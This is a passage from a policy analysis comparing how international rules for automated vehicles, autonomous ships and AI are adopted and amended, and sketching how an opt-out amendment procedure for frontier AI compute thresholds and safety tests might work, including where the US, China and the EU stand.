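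The rules set no numerical threshold for "no unreasonable risk", so officials have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. This helps the rules stay current, because a company can switch to a new kind of sensor or software without an amendment. Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety, calls the approach technology neutral in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A draft guidance document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds explanations and examples but no new obligations, so governments can presumably update it more easily than the rules. The disadvantage of relying on officials' judgement is that two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

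### The version that takes effect by silence

The forum adopted the requirements in two legal forms because it administers two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, governments approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The revised agreement, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision* (2015), requires four fifths of the parties present and voting to support a new UN Regulation. The UN then notifies all the parties, and the regulation counts as adopted six months later unless more than one fifth of them have disagreed.

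Press reports differed on when this would happen. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in "roughly one month", while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The official notice supports the later date. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026, so the objection period ends on 30 January 2027. If no more than a fifth of the parties have disagreed by then, the regulation, No. 185, enters into force that day. The one-month estimate may have come from the time it took to send the notice, which went out five weeks after the vote.

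The one-fifth threshold for blocking a regulation is lower than those at ICAO and the IMO. The agreement has roughly 60 parties, so about thirteen objections would be enough. The European Union casts one vote for each of its 27 members, so it could block a regulation alone, either by voting against it in the forum or by objecting afterwards. It is very unlikely to block this one because the European Commission recommended voting for it.

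Under an earlier text of the 1958 Agreement (United Nations, 1994), blocking a rule required objections from more than one third of the parties. Governments outside the EU were concerned about the voting rules during the revision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Revision 3 of the 1958 Agreement* (2014). The revised thresholds let a fairly small group of these governments block a rule that the EU wants.

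A government that does not want to be bound can disagree, which counts towards the one fifth, or tell the UN that it agrees with the regulation but won't start applying it yet. The WHO's procedure lacks the second option. Under the 1958 Agreement, a government can start applying a regulation later with 60 days' notice and stop with a year's notice.

Amendments are harder to opt out of. Only the parties that apply a regulation can vote on changes to it, again by a four-fifths majority, and only they can object during the next six months. If no more than a fifth object, the amendment binds all of them, including the objectors. A government that can't accept the change has to stop applying the whole regulation, whereas under SOLAS it could refuse the amendment and keep the rest. The 1958 rule avoids having different countries bound by different versions, as they now are under the International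 Health Regulations, but it could also lead a country to abandon a regulation over one clause.

The forum meets three times a year, so a change could become binding seven or eight months after a vote. Manufacturers with a new design may not have to wait that long, because a government can ask the other parties that apply a regulation to let it approve a single vehicle type whose technology the regulation's drafters did not foresee. This also requires a four-fifths vote.

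Applying a regulation mainly means accepting other countries' approvals. If Japan approves a driverless car under the new regulation, Germany must let the manufacturer sell it without further tests. Germany can keep its own rules as an alternative route to market. Carmakers have a strong reason to want their governments to take part, because one approval opens many markets.

Under mutual recognition, every country also relies on the others' officials. A manufacturer could take its safety case to the authority it expects to be most lenient, much as a shipowner can choose a flag. To limit this risk, the agreement requires authorities to be technically competent and to check regularly that production matches the approved type. A country that finds approved vehicles breaking the technical requirements can ban their sale and use until the manufacturer fixes them. If the fault remains after three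 months, or six with an extension, the authority that approved them must withdraw the approval. These checks work better for a faulty part than for a weak safety argument, because officials can disagree about an argument without anyone being clearly wrong.

The forum also adopted 92 amendments to adapt its older regulations to automated vehicles, including those without a steering wheel or pedals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). All go through the same six-month period. If two thirds of the parties had to accept each one formally, as under the 1960 SOLAS convention, governments would need to send thousands of letters before driverless cars could meet the ordinary rules on brakes and lights.

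### The version that covers the United States and China

The United States and China have not joined the 1958 Agreement. Both belong to a parallel 1998 agreement, which has 40 parties according to the United Nations, including the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada. American law relies on self-certification, under which manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the rules and the government checks afterwards. The 1958 Agreement does not suit that system well because it is about recognising government approvals.

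The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) requires consensus, so one objection from a party present and voting can stop a global technical regulation. Tacit acceptance plays only a small part. If a government objects but does not explain why in writing within 60 days, its vote counts as in favour.

The global regulation on automated driving took effect on the day of the vote only in the sense that the UN entered it in a register. A government that voted for it must put it through its own lawmaking process and try to decide quickly. It can still decide not to adopt the regulation if it gives the UN its reasons. If it has not decided within a year, it must report on its progress every year until it does. A government that abstained has none of these duties.

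In February 2026 the United States was still asking for information before settling its position, according to ABC Color's *La ONU presenta un proyecto de normativa global para los vehículos autónomos* (2026). By June it had endorsed the text, a UNECE official told Xinhua (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). The US road safety agency, NHTSA, leads the American delegation, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). After a vote in favour, NHTSA asks for public comments and then either issues a final rule or drops the matter. Assuming the United States voted in favour, it must decide by 24 June 2027 or send its first progress report within the following 60 days.

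China seems likely to move sooner. Its industry ministry says it is speeding up work on mandatory national standards that build on the global regulation, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай участва в разработването на първия глобален технически регламент*. These would add more detailed requirements, including user training. The ministry also says China led the drafting of the regulation's core content. China therefore helped write the common rules but kept full control over what becomes law at home.

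Updating the global regulation will also be harder. An amendment needs consensus again, and each government that votes for it must then put the change through its own domestic process. A country can change its national version after notifying the UN, so national versions may come to differ.

The two agreements allow an unusual comparison because the same forum adopted closely related requirements on the same day under opposite defaults. In a few years it should be possible to count how many countries apply each version. The effect of the defaults will be hard to isolate, because the countries outside the 1958 Agreement have different legal systems and many others belong to both treaties. Exports will also complicate the comparison, since a Chinese or American company that wants to sell driverless cars in Europe will probably have to meet the UN Regulation whatever its own government decides.

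### Why the IMO started with a voluntary code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code for autonomous ships in May 2026. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more that are controlled remotely or operate without human intervention, even if there are people on board. Like the driving rules, it mainly sets goals rather than prescribing equipment. Owners must assess the risks, protect the ship's systems from cyberattacks and plan for fires and rescues. The master remains responsible for the ship, even when working from an office on land.

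The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | The voluntary code takes effect |
| December 2026 | The Committee starts to plan an "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | Work begins on a mandatory code and a new SOLAS chapter |
| By 1 July 2030 | The Committee adopts the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | The mandatory code enters into force |

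The IMO presents the voluntary period as a chance for governments to test the code. Few ships sail without a crew today, so regulators have little evidence about what goes wrong. During the experience-building phase, governments will submit data on how the code works in practice, and the IMO will use it to decide what to change, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026).

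Some basic questions are also still open. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, points out that an advanced draft of the code defined autonomous ships as working without human involvement but required human oversight. She also asks whether an autonomous ship that gathers information by accident would lose its right to pass through another country's waters, and whether the law of the sea covers pollution that no human caused. The pollution question seems less serious, since a company still chose to send the ship to sea.

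Governments have another reason to wait, because under SOLAS's four-year cycle a mistake in a binding code could last for years. The Committee can presumably revise a voluntary code whenever it meets. Doubtful governments also have less reason to fight the code during a trial, because it doesn't bind them.

The drawback of the trial is that, until 2032, a flag state can ignore the code and inspectors in foreign ports can't detain a ship just for breaching it, although the ship must still comply with SOLAS. The planned adoption deadline is exactly 18 months before the 2032 cycle date, so even a short delay could push entry into force to 2036 unless the Committee makes an exception.

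### A convention that every party must agree to change

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is much broader than the rules for cars and ships. It commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or private companies use AI.

Under Article 28 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Committee of Ministers can approve an amendment, but it takes effect only 30 days after "all Parties" have accepted it (Council of Europe, 2024). This is stricter than the two-thirds rule that stalled amendments to the 1960 SOLAS convention, because a single government that never answers can block a change for everyone. The rule does protect parties from outside Europe, which have no seat on the Committee of Ministers, by giving them a veto over changes to their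 obligations.

The rigid clause may do less harm than it would in a technical treaty, because the convention contains principles such as transparency and accountability, with no test scores or limits on computing power that would soon go out of date. Its parties can also meet to recommend how to interpret it, and governments can add separate agreements that bind only those that join. But governments would need another instrument for detailed safety standards, because the convention gives them no practical way to keep such standards current.

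### How long the rules took

| Rule | Time to draft | Adopted | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving (both versions) | Ten years of groundwork, including two of intensive drafting | 24 June 2026 | UN Regulation from 30 January 2027 unless blocked; global regulation when each country adopts it |
| Autonomous ships | About eight years, from the first reviews in 2018 | May 2026 | Planned for January 2032 |
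| Council of Europe convention | About two years, from 2022 | 17 May 2024 | After ratification |

The working group finished its draft of the driving rules in January 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so the UN Regulation will have needed a further year to become binding. The intensive drafting took two years, about as long as a typical ICAO Standard takes to reach adoption. The work was at least predictable. Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN* reports that the UN said in 2024 that the rules could be ready by mid-2026, and they were.

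Driverless cars have also spread more slowly than many people expected ten years ago, which gave governments time to agree on rules before most countries had many of them on their roads.

The Council of Europe moved faster partly because its convention is less detailed. Negotiators had a full working draft by July 2023 (Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023)) and adopted the final text ten months later. The convention lets each government choose how to apply the principles to private companies, which avoided one of the hardest arguments.

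### How far cars and ships resemble general-purpose AI

The duties on carmakers would transfer fairly well to developers of general-purpose AI, who could also run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, and report incidents after release. These duties suit systems that regulators cannot test exhaustively, such as chatbots and driverless cars. They also don't depend on a particular design, so they should need fewer amendments than a rule that names a specific test.

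The safety standard would be much harder to transfer to general-purpose AI. A driverless car has one task, and officials can compare it with a competent human driver, using decades of accident records. A general-purpose system may write software, give medical advice and help with chemistry. No single human is a benchmark for all these tasks, and there is almost no accident record for the worst dangers, such as help with a biological weapon. Two authorities would probably disagree more often about whether a risk was unreasonable, so recognising each other's approvals would be riskier.

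Countries can also control vehicles and ships more easily than AI models, because a car has to reach a buyer in a particular country and a ship has to enter a port. People can use an AI model over the internet from almost anywhere, and copies of a model with published weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can spread without inspection. Governments could still restrict companies that sell access in their markets, but that would not stop every user.

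Opting out also matters less for cars than for general-purpose AI. If a country stays out of the UN Regulation and allows badly tested cars, the victims will mostly be on its own roads, whereas a dangerous general-purpose system could harm people in countries that followed every rule.

A powerful AI system could also do damage earlier than a car, while its developer is still testing it or using it internally. Vehicle approval happens before sale, which makes sense because a car in a laboratory threatens few people. An AI rule that applied only when a product went on sale would miss this earlier stage. The Council of Europe's convention also mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use, and it excludes national defence entirely.

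## What would an opt-out procedure for frontier AI look like, and would it be fast enough?

An opt-out procedure for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would probably combine a short treaty that states ratify once with annexes of thresholds and tests that a majority can change. Governments have not negotiated one, and existing proposals draw more on the certificates and inspections used by ICAO and the IMO than on their amendment rules. At AI's recent pace, a safety test could be out of date within a year, so the procedure would be fast enough only if governments also drafted standards much faster than they do for ships and aircraft.

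### What the proposals borrow

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to put international standards into law and show that it can enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. This scheme is closer to the American ratings of foreign aviation regulators than to ICAO's annexes.

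The standards might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, counted to measure the computing used in training). Under the plan, this threshold is expected to change as algorithms improve. The plan lists several ways to give powerful states more influence over decisions, including weighted voting and permanent board seats. One possible template is the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves places for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A state that disliked a new standard could keep its own rule, but it might lose its certificate and with it access to other members' markets.

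Trager and his co-authors also suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Enforcement would then continue unless states acted together to stop it, which applies the logic of opt-out rulemaking to penalties. They concede that if a major market left, others might follow.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) compare four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The one closest to ICAO would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow while AI changes quickly, and that models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. They suggest faster expert bodies, expedited procedures and, for urgent risks, starting with a small group of leading states. A small group decides more easily but may find it harder to recruit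 other countries later.

The most detailed rule for changing technical limits is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to prevent the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities, so its limits are strict. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². A technical body can propose changes to these limits, but the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, can each veto any change.

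If the technical body's director thinks waiting would create a security risk, the director can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so it fails if the two governments do nothing. For ordinary changes, the draft seems to treat their silence as consent. Other parties have no vote and cannot refuse a change. They can only leave, on twelve months' notice, and must first give up their large chip clusters or disable them permanently.

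Newer proposals also rely on restricting access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify national rules. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips. The World Internet Conference describes ICAO and the IMO as useful precedents but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

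*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how states might relax or end such limits. It quotes Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, under which a party generally cannot leave a treaty with no withdrawal provision unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Drafters of an AI treaty would therefore have to settle the terms of exit at the start.

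### What belongs in the treaty and what in the annex

The main treaty should contain the provisions that parliaments would want to approve themselves, such as the duty to regulate developers, inspectors' powers and the list of subjects that annexes may cover. It should also contain the amendment procedure. The Health Assembly used its opt-out rule to shorten the time states have to opt out of future amendments, and an AI treaty could prevent this by requiring ratification for any such change.

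Technical details should stay out of the main treaty because ratifying changes can take years, as it has for the IMO's founding convention. Even the definition of training compute belongs in an annex. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a disagreement over whether to count only the first stage of training or also later improvements and the compute used to run the model. If the main treaty counted only the first stage, a developer could move work to later stages and stay under the limit until states ratified a correction. MIRI's draft partly addresses this with a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of older models.

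### Who votes, and who can refuse

An elected council can meet often and decide quickly, as ICAO's does, but it leaves most members without a vote. A vote of all parties gives the rule more legitimacy but takes longer to arrange. As a compromise, a council with reserved seats for leading AI states could propose amendments, and all parties could adopt them by a two-thirds majority.

The refusal period has to give parliaments enough time to act without letting standards fall behind the technology. Ten months was too short for seven governments that supported the 2024 health amendments. A six-month period, like the one for the new driving rules, would probably be too short for more of them. An AI treaty could copy MARPOL's notice of express approval, so that governments waiting for their parliaments would not have to object formally.

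Arms control already has a shorter procedure. According to MIRI's notes, the Chemical Weapons Convention has easier rules for technical changes than for amendments. If the convention's Executive Council recommends a technical change, it counts as approved unless a party objects within 90 days. A single objection sends the change to a conference of all the parties. This protects every government from surprise, but tacit acceptance would achieve little if one determined state objected each time.

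The hardest choice is whether to let a state opt out alone, because a dangerous system developed in one country can harm people in others. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention offers a possible compromise, since states can keep their own rules of the air at home but must follow ICAO's over the high seas. An AI treaty could let a state choose how to license and inspect its developers, but not let it opt out of the safety tests for models that people abroad can use. States would give up more control than they do in aviation, because most large AI services cross borders.

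If some states can opt out, the others need a lawful way to respond. A clause like the "no more favourable treatment" rule in shipping would let them require the test before an objector's models entered their markets. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that those with trade or finance provisions did much better.

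### What would replace tonnage?

Computing capacity is the obvious substitute for ship tonnage, since a rule that most of the world's AI data centres ignored would achieve little. But the United States probably hosts more than half of the world's AI computing capacity by itself, whereas several large ship registries have to act together to reach half of the world's tonnage. If the tonnage test were copied exactly, the United States could probably block any amendment for everyone.

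A treaty could let states block an amendment only if at least four of them object and together they hold half of the capacity. The United States would then need three other states to stop an amendment, though it could still refuse to be bound itself. The EU's Council of Ministers has a similar rule, which prevents its three largest countries from blocking a law by population alone. Alternatively, the treaty could count no more than, say, a quarter of the total capacity for any one state.

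Capacity is also harder to count than tonnage. Every merchant ship has a measured size and a flag, but no public register lists the world's AI chips. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring an ownership registry with a unique number for each piece of specialised hardware. MIRI's draft would have governments update their lists of large chip clusters at least every 90 days. Without records like these, states could dispute each other's voting weight whenever a vote was close.

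The treaty would also have to decide which country a data centre's capacity counts towards. If an American company builds one in the Gulf, counting by location gives the weight to the host country. This could create the equivalent of open shipping registers, with small states gaining votes from foreign companies' equipment. Counting by ownership would favour the countries where the companies are based, in this case the United States, even though the host government controls the building and its power supply.

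### An annex amended step by step

Suppose 90 states have joined a treaty whose annex sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify its national regulator before training a model above the threshold, and the model must pass certain safety tests before anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff.

A year later, algorithms have improved. MIRI's draft relies on an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in cost every two years, which is almost the same rate. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations when the annex was written now needs about 3.3 × 10²⁴, so developers can reach the same capability without any tests. The technical body therefore proposes to lower the threshold to 3 × 10²⁴:

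| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The technical body publishes its proposal, with evidence from national regulators |
| 3 | Governments and companies finish commenting |
| 4 | The parties vote. If 81 take part, 54 must vote in favour |
| 4 | The treaty's secretariat notifies all 90 parties, and the six-month refusal period begins |
| 10 | The amendment counts as accepted unless more than 30 parties have objected, or at least four parties with half of the computing capacity |
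| 12 | The new threshold applies to training runs that start from this date |

This is a fast timetable by international standards, but by month 12, when the new threshold takes effect, the same capability needs only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is already nearly three times too high. After a 16-month wait, as for most MARPOL amendments, it would be about four times too high, and after 24 months about eight times.

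The drafters could avoid this by choosing the threshold they expect to need when the amendment takes effect, in this case about 10²⁴. They could also have the annex lower the threshold by two thirds every year unless the parties voted to stop it. The rule would then take effect and stay current without the parties having to act.

An automatic reduction could lower the threshold too slowly or too quickly. Progress isn't steady, and a single invention could suddenly leave the threshold too high. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself. By the draft's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and each reduction would bring in more. If algorithms stopped improving, regulators would spend more and more of their time on models that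 posed no new danger.

If one party objects in month 9, the amendment does not bind it, and its developers can train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations without the tests. Other parties can still keep the model out of their markets until it passes. That would matter to a company that sells subscriptions, but hardly at all to one that publishes its model for anyone to download.

A required test is harder to amend than a number. If the annex printed the questions, 90 governments and every developer could read them during the refusal period, and a company could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. The results would be weak evidence of safety. The annex should therefore specify the danger the test must measure and the result a model must achieve, and let the technical body keep the questions secret and replace them without a vote.

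### The European Union's delegated acts

The European Union can already update a compute threshold without passing a new law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms have improved. The Commission does this by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers granted by an EU law. It must consult experts from the member countries, and it usually publishes a draft for four weeks of comments. The European Parliament and the Council of ministers then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change enters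 into force.

This is a form of tacit acceptance that depends on the silence of two institutions rather than 27 governments. Parliament can block the change with a majority of all its members, and the Council with a qualified majority of governments. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then continues unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

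An outvoted country cannot opt out of a delegated act. EU members accept this because they share a parliament and a court, and because the Commission can change only the details the law allows. An international AI body would have none of these institutions at first, so governments would probably insist on a right to refuse.

An outdated threshold in the AI Act would also do less harm than an outdated fixed limit, because the threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite the amount of computing used to train it, and the Commission can apply the stricter duties to a capable model below the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* similarly describes compute thresholds as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Such a filter can be somewhat wrong without the whole system failing, provided that regulators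 can still examine a model it misses.

According to the review, proposals for international agreements also tend to set lower thresholds than legislation does. The Trager plan's example of 10²⁴ is a tenth of the EU figure, so it could go somewhat longer without an update before dangerous models fell below it.

### How much AI could change during the wait

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50 percent success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Recent estimates suggest that the length AI systems can manage doubles about every four months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using a stricter 80 percent success rate, and the AI company Anthropic said "roughly every four months" in June.

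At that rate, the number of doublings is the wait in months divided by four. The table also shows the growth under two of METR's own estimates from January 2026, which put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024.

| Wait | Example | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length | If doubling takes 196 days | If doubling takes 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | EU objection period | 0.75 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
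| 8 months | ICAO, adoption to application | 2 | 4 times | 2.4 times | 7 times |
| 12 months | Health Regulations, notice to entry into force | 3 | 8 times | 3.6 times | 17 times |
| 16 months | MARPOL, adoption to entry into force | 4 | 16 times | 5.6 times | 44 times |
| 24 months | Upper end of the IMO's usual range | 6 | 64 times | 13 times | About 300 times |

Suppose governments adopt a test built around tasks that take a person two hours, because those are the longest that current systems can manage. After 12 months, systems could handle 16-hour tasks, and after 24 months, 128-hour tasks, or more than three working weeks. A system that passed the old test could have abilities that nobody had examined.

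These figures are rough. METR's tasks are mostly software work, which is easier to check automatically than medicine or management, and a system that succeeds half the time may still be too unreliable to use. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest part of the trend is the least certain. In March 2026 it corrected an assumption that had inflated recent values by as much as a quarter. The table assumes the trend continues, but it could slow if chips, electricity or money ran short, or speed up if AI systems took over more of the research.

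Being able to complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily make a system more dangerous. A system might become eight times better at long programming jobs without becoming any more useful to someone building a weapon. It could also become dangerous after a single small improvement.

A compute threshold goes out of date more slowly than a test based on task length. After a year, the threshold would be about three times too high, while the tasks models can complete would be eight times longer. Part of the growth in task length comes from training with more compute, and models trained that way remain above the threshold. A 12-month procedure therefore looks tolerable for a compute threshold with some margin built in, but too slow for a list of specific tests.

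### Saving time before the vote

Drafting usually takes longer than the refusal period. ICAO takes about two years to draft a typical Standard, and the IMO took about eight to draft its code for autonomous ships. At four months per doubling, cutting a 16-month wait to six months would save two and a half doublings, while cutting a two-year drafting period to six months would save four and a half.

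Revising an old rule may be easier than agreeing on a new one. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) compared 366 proposals made since 1991 at the Antarctic Treaty's meetings, where any consultative party present can block a substantive measure. It found that governments were considerably more likely to adopt a proposal at the first meeting if it changed an existing arrangement than if it created a new one. Some of the difference probably arises because revisions are smaller and less controversial. Still, the finding suggests that governments should adopt a simple AI annex early and improve it later, instead of spending years on a complete one.

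The drafters also need up-to-date evidence, much of which AI companies keep secret. An organisation that learned their methods in order to set good standards could leak them to rivals. But Trager and colleagues point out that regulators can estimate how efficient algorithms have become from the computing used to train each model and its test results, without seeing the algorithms. If companies had to report both, a technical body could recalculate a compute threshold in weeks. MIRI's draft would also let its technical body test models trained within the limits to check whether the limits were still low enough.

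### Acting before the refusal period ends

An emergency amendment takes effect before states debate it. The existing agencies offer little to copy, since even the fastest SOLAS amendments take about 18 months. The thirty-day rule in MIRI's draft is much quicker, but it lets either the United States or China end an emergency limit simply by withholding approval. A broader treaty could let an emergency limit stand for six months unless a majority of the council cancelled it, which is long enough for the ordinary procedure to catch up. The treaty should also stop the director from renewing the same limit indefinitely, so that emergency powers don't replace the vote.

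The emergency power could apply only to tightening limits, and loosening one would require a full vote. A mistaken restriction costs companies money and delays useful products, but governments can reverse it, whereas they cannot recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. Countries that hope to catch up in AI might object that this makes every limit easier to impose than to remove, so the treaty would probably need regular reviews at which old restrictions expire unless the parties renew them.

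Provisional application is a milder remedy. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty before it enters into force if they agree, and an AI treaty could allow the same for amendments. Governments that were ready could apply an amendment at once, while the rest waited for the refusal period to end. Shipping already allows voluntary early application, as with the dangerous goods amendments of May 2026. Early application would work especially well for AI if the few countries with leading developers took part, because most of the other parties would have no frontier models to test.

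A government whose constitution requires a parliamentary vote could not always apply an amendment early. It could still ask its companies to comply voluntarily, and companies that expected the rule to become binding would have some reason to agree.

Governments can also write rules as goals, which need fewer amendments. The IMO did this with its code for autonomous ships, which requires them to be as safe as conventional ships. An AI rule might require a developer to show that its model does not significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon. That requirement would still apply, without a new vote, if computing costs fell or a new kind of algorithm replaced the current one.

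As with driverless cars, national regulators would have to judge each developer's evidence, and a regulator with three technical staff might accept an argument that a better-funded regulator would reject. Trager and colleagues would let the international organisation monitor companies for countries that asked for help, which would partly solve this problem. Technical guidance could also set out which tests count as good evidence, and experts could revise it every few months. But guidance isn't binding, so a government that wanted to protect its own developers could ignore each new version without having to opt out.

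## Would the states that lead in AI stay bound?

Given their current positions, the United States would probably not join a binding procedure, and China would probably want to keep the final say over what became law at home. Opt-out rules stop one government from vetoing a standard for everyone, but that government can still refuse the standard for itself or leave the treaty. In most fields the other states can carry on without it, but the United States and China host nearly all the leading frontier AI developers, so a standard that either of them refused could fail even if every other country applied it.

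### Why one absence matters more than in aviation

If a country stops applying ICAO's maintenance rules, other governments can ban its airlines and go on flying safely. The airlines lose foreign routes, and their own passengers are the people most likely to die in a crash. Foreigners sometimes take the country's domestic flights, but most of the harm stays within the country.

A country that refused an AI safety standard might benefit, because its developers could release models sooner and projects might move there from stricter countries. Other countries would share the risk, since criminals anywhere could use a badly tested model to break into a hospital's computers. This is a free-rider problem, made worse by the possibility that the free rider is the country with the largest AI industry.

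One leading state's refusal would also affect the other's choice. The United States would want a binding standard in large part to be assured that Chinese developers follow it too, and China would want the same assurance. ICAO's carbon-offsetting scheme dealt with a similar worry by exempting a route for all airlines if the country at either end stayed out. An AI treaty could likewise suspend an amendment for both countries if either refused it. Refusing would then give neither country a competitive advantage, but either could block most of what the amendment was meant to achieve.

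Leaving is also easy in practice. MIRI's draft treaty would require a state to give up its large chip clusters before withdrawing, but it is hard to see who would force the United States to comply.

### Where the leading governments stand

American policy relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI). The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

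Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor assesses both, and a committee of the board oversees everything. The duties resemble those in the new driving rules, but the accord names no common auditor or test method, and nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of it as "police yourselves". But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law, according to the accord.

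Trump was blunter about international rules at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports the word as "robust" rather than "globalist", which would make this an objection to strict rules of any kind. Either objection would apply to a binding international safety standard.

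The United States does support some common technical rules, however. In June it endorsed the global regulation on automated driving, which could not pass over its objection and leaves the final decision to its own road safety agency. An opt-out procedure would remove that veto and weaken the agency's control over the final decision. A later president may be more willing to accept this, but the treaty would last only if the next president also kept to it.

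Talks with China have moved faster than talks on any wider treaty. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", a further exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the subject super intelligence.

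Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions, so the commitment may be looser than Bessent made it sound.

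None of this commits either government to a common standard, but it could help produce one, because a technical body would need the test methods and incident reports that the two sides have talked about sharing.

China's domestic rules require companies to register generative AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Internationally, China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In both, it emphasises the role of the United Nations and every country's right to develop AI, and opposes technological barriers. China has not offered to let a majority bind it. It appeared to favour explicit acceptance for the Net-Zero Framework, and it kept control over how the driving rules it helped to write will apply in China.

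The European Union has gone furthest in binding law. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The rules cover American and Chinese companies that sell there. The EU would therefore give up little by accepting an international standard, and it might file differences to protect stricter rules of its own, as it did over aviation emissions. But the EU, though the most willing to be bound, is home to few frontier developers.

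### What could replace port inspection?

A port can detain a ship because the ship has to dock. AI developers also need things from other countries, including customers, chips, rented computing power and possibly insurance, and each gives somebody a way to put pressure on them.

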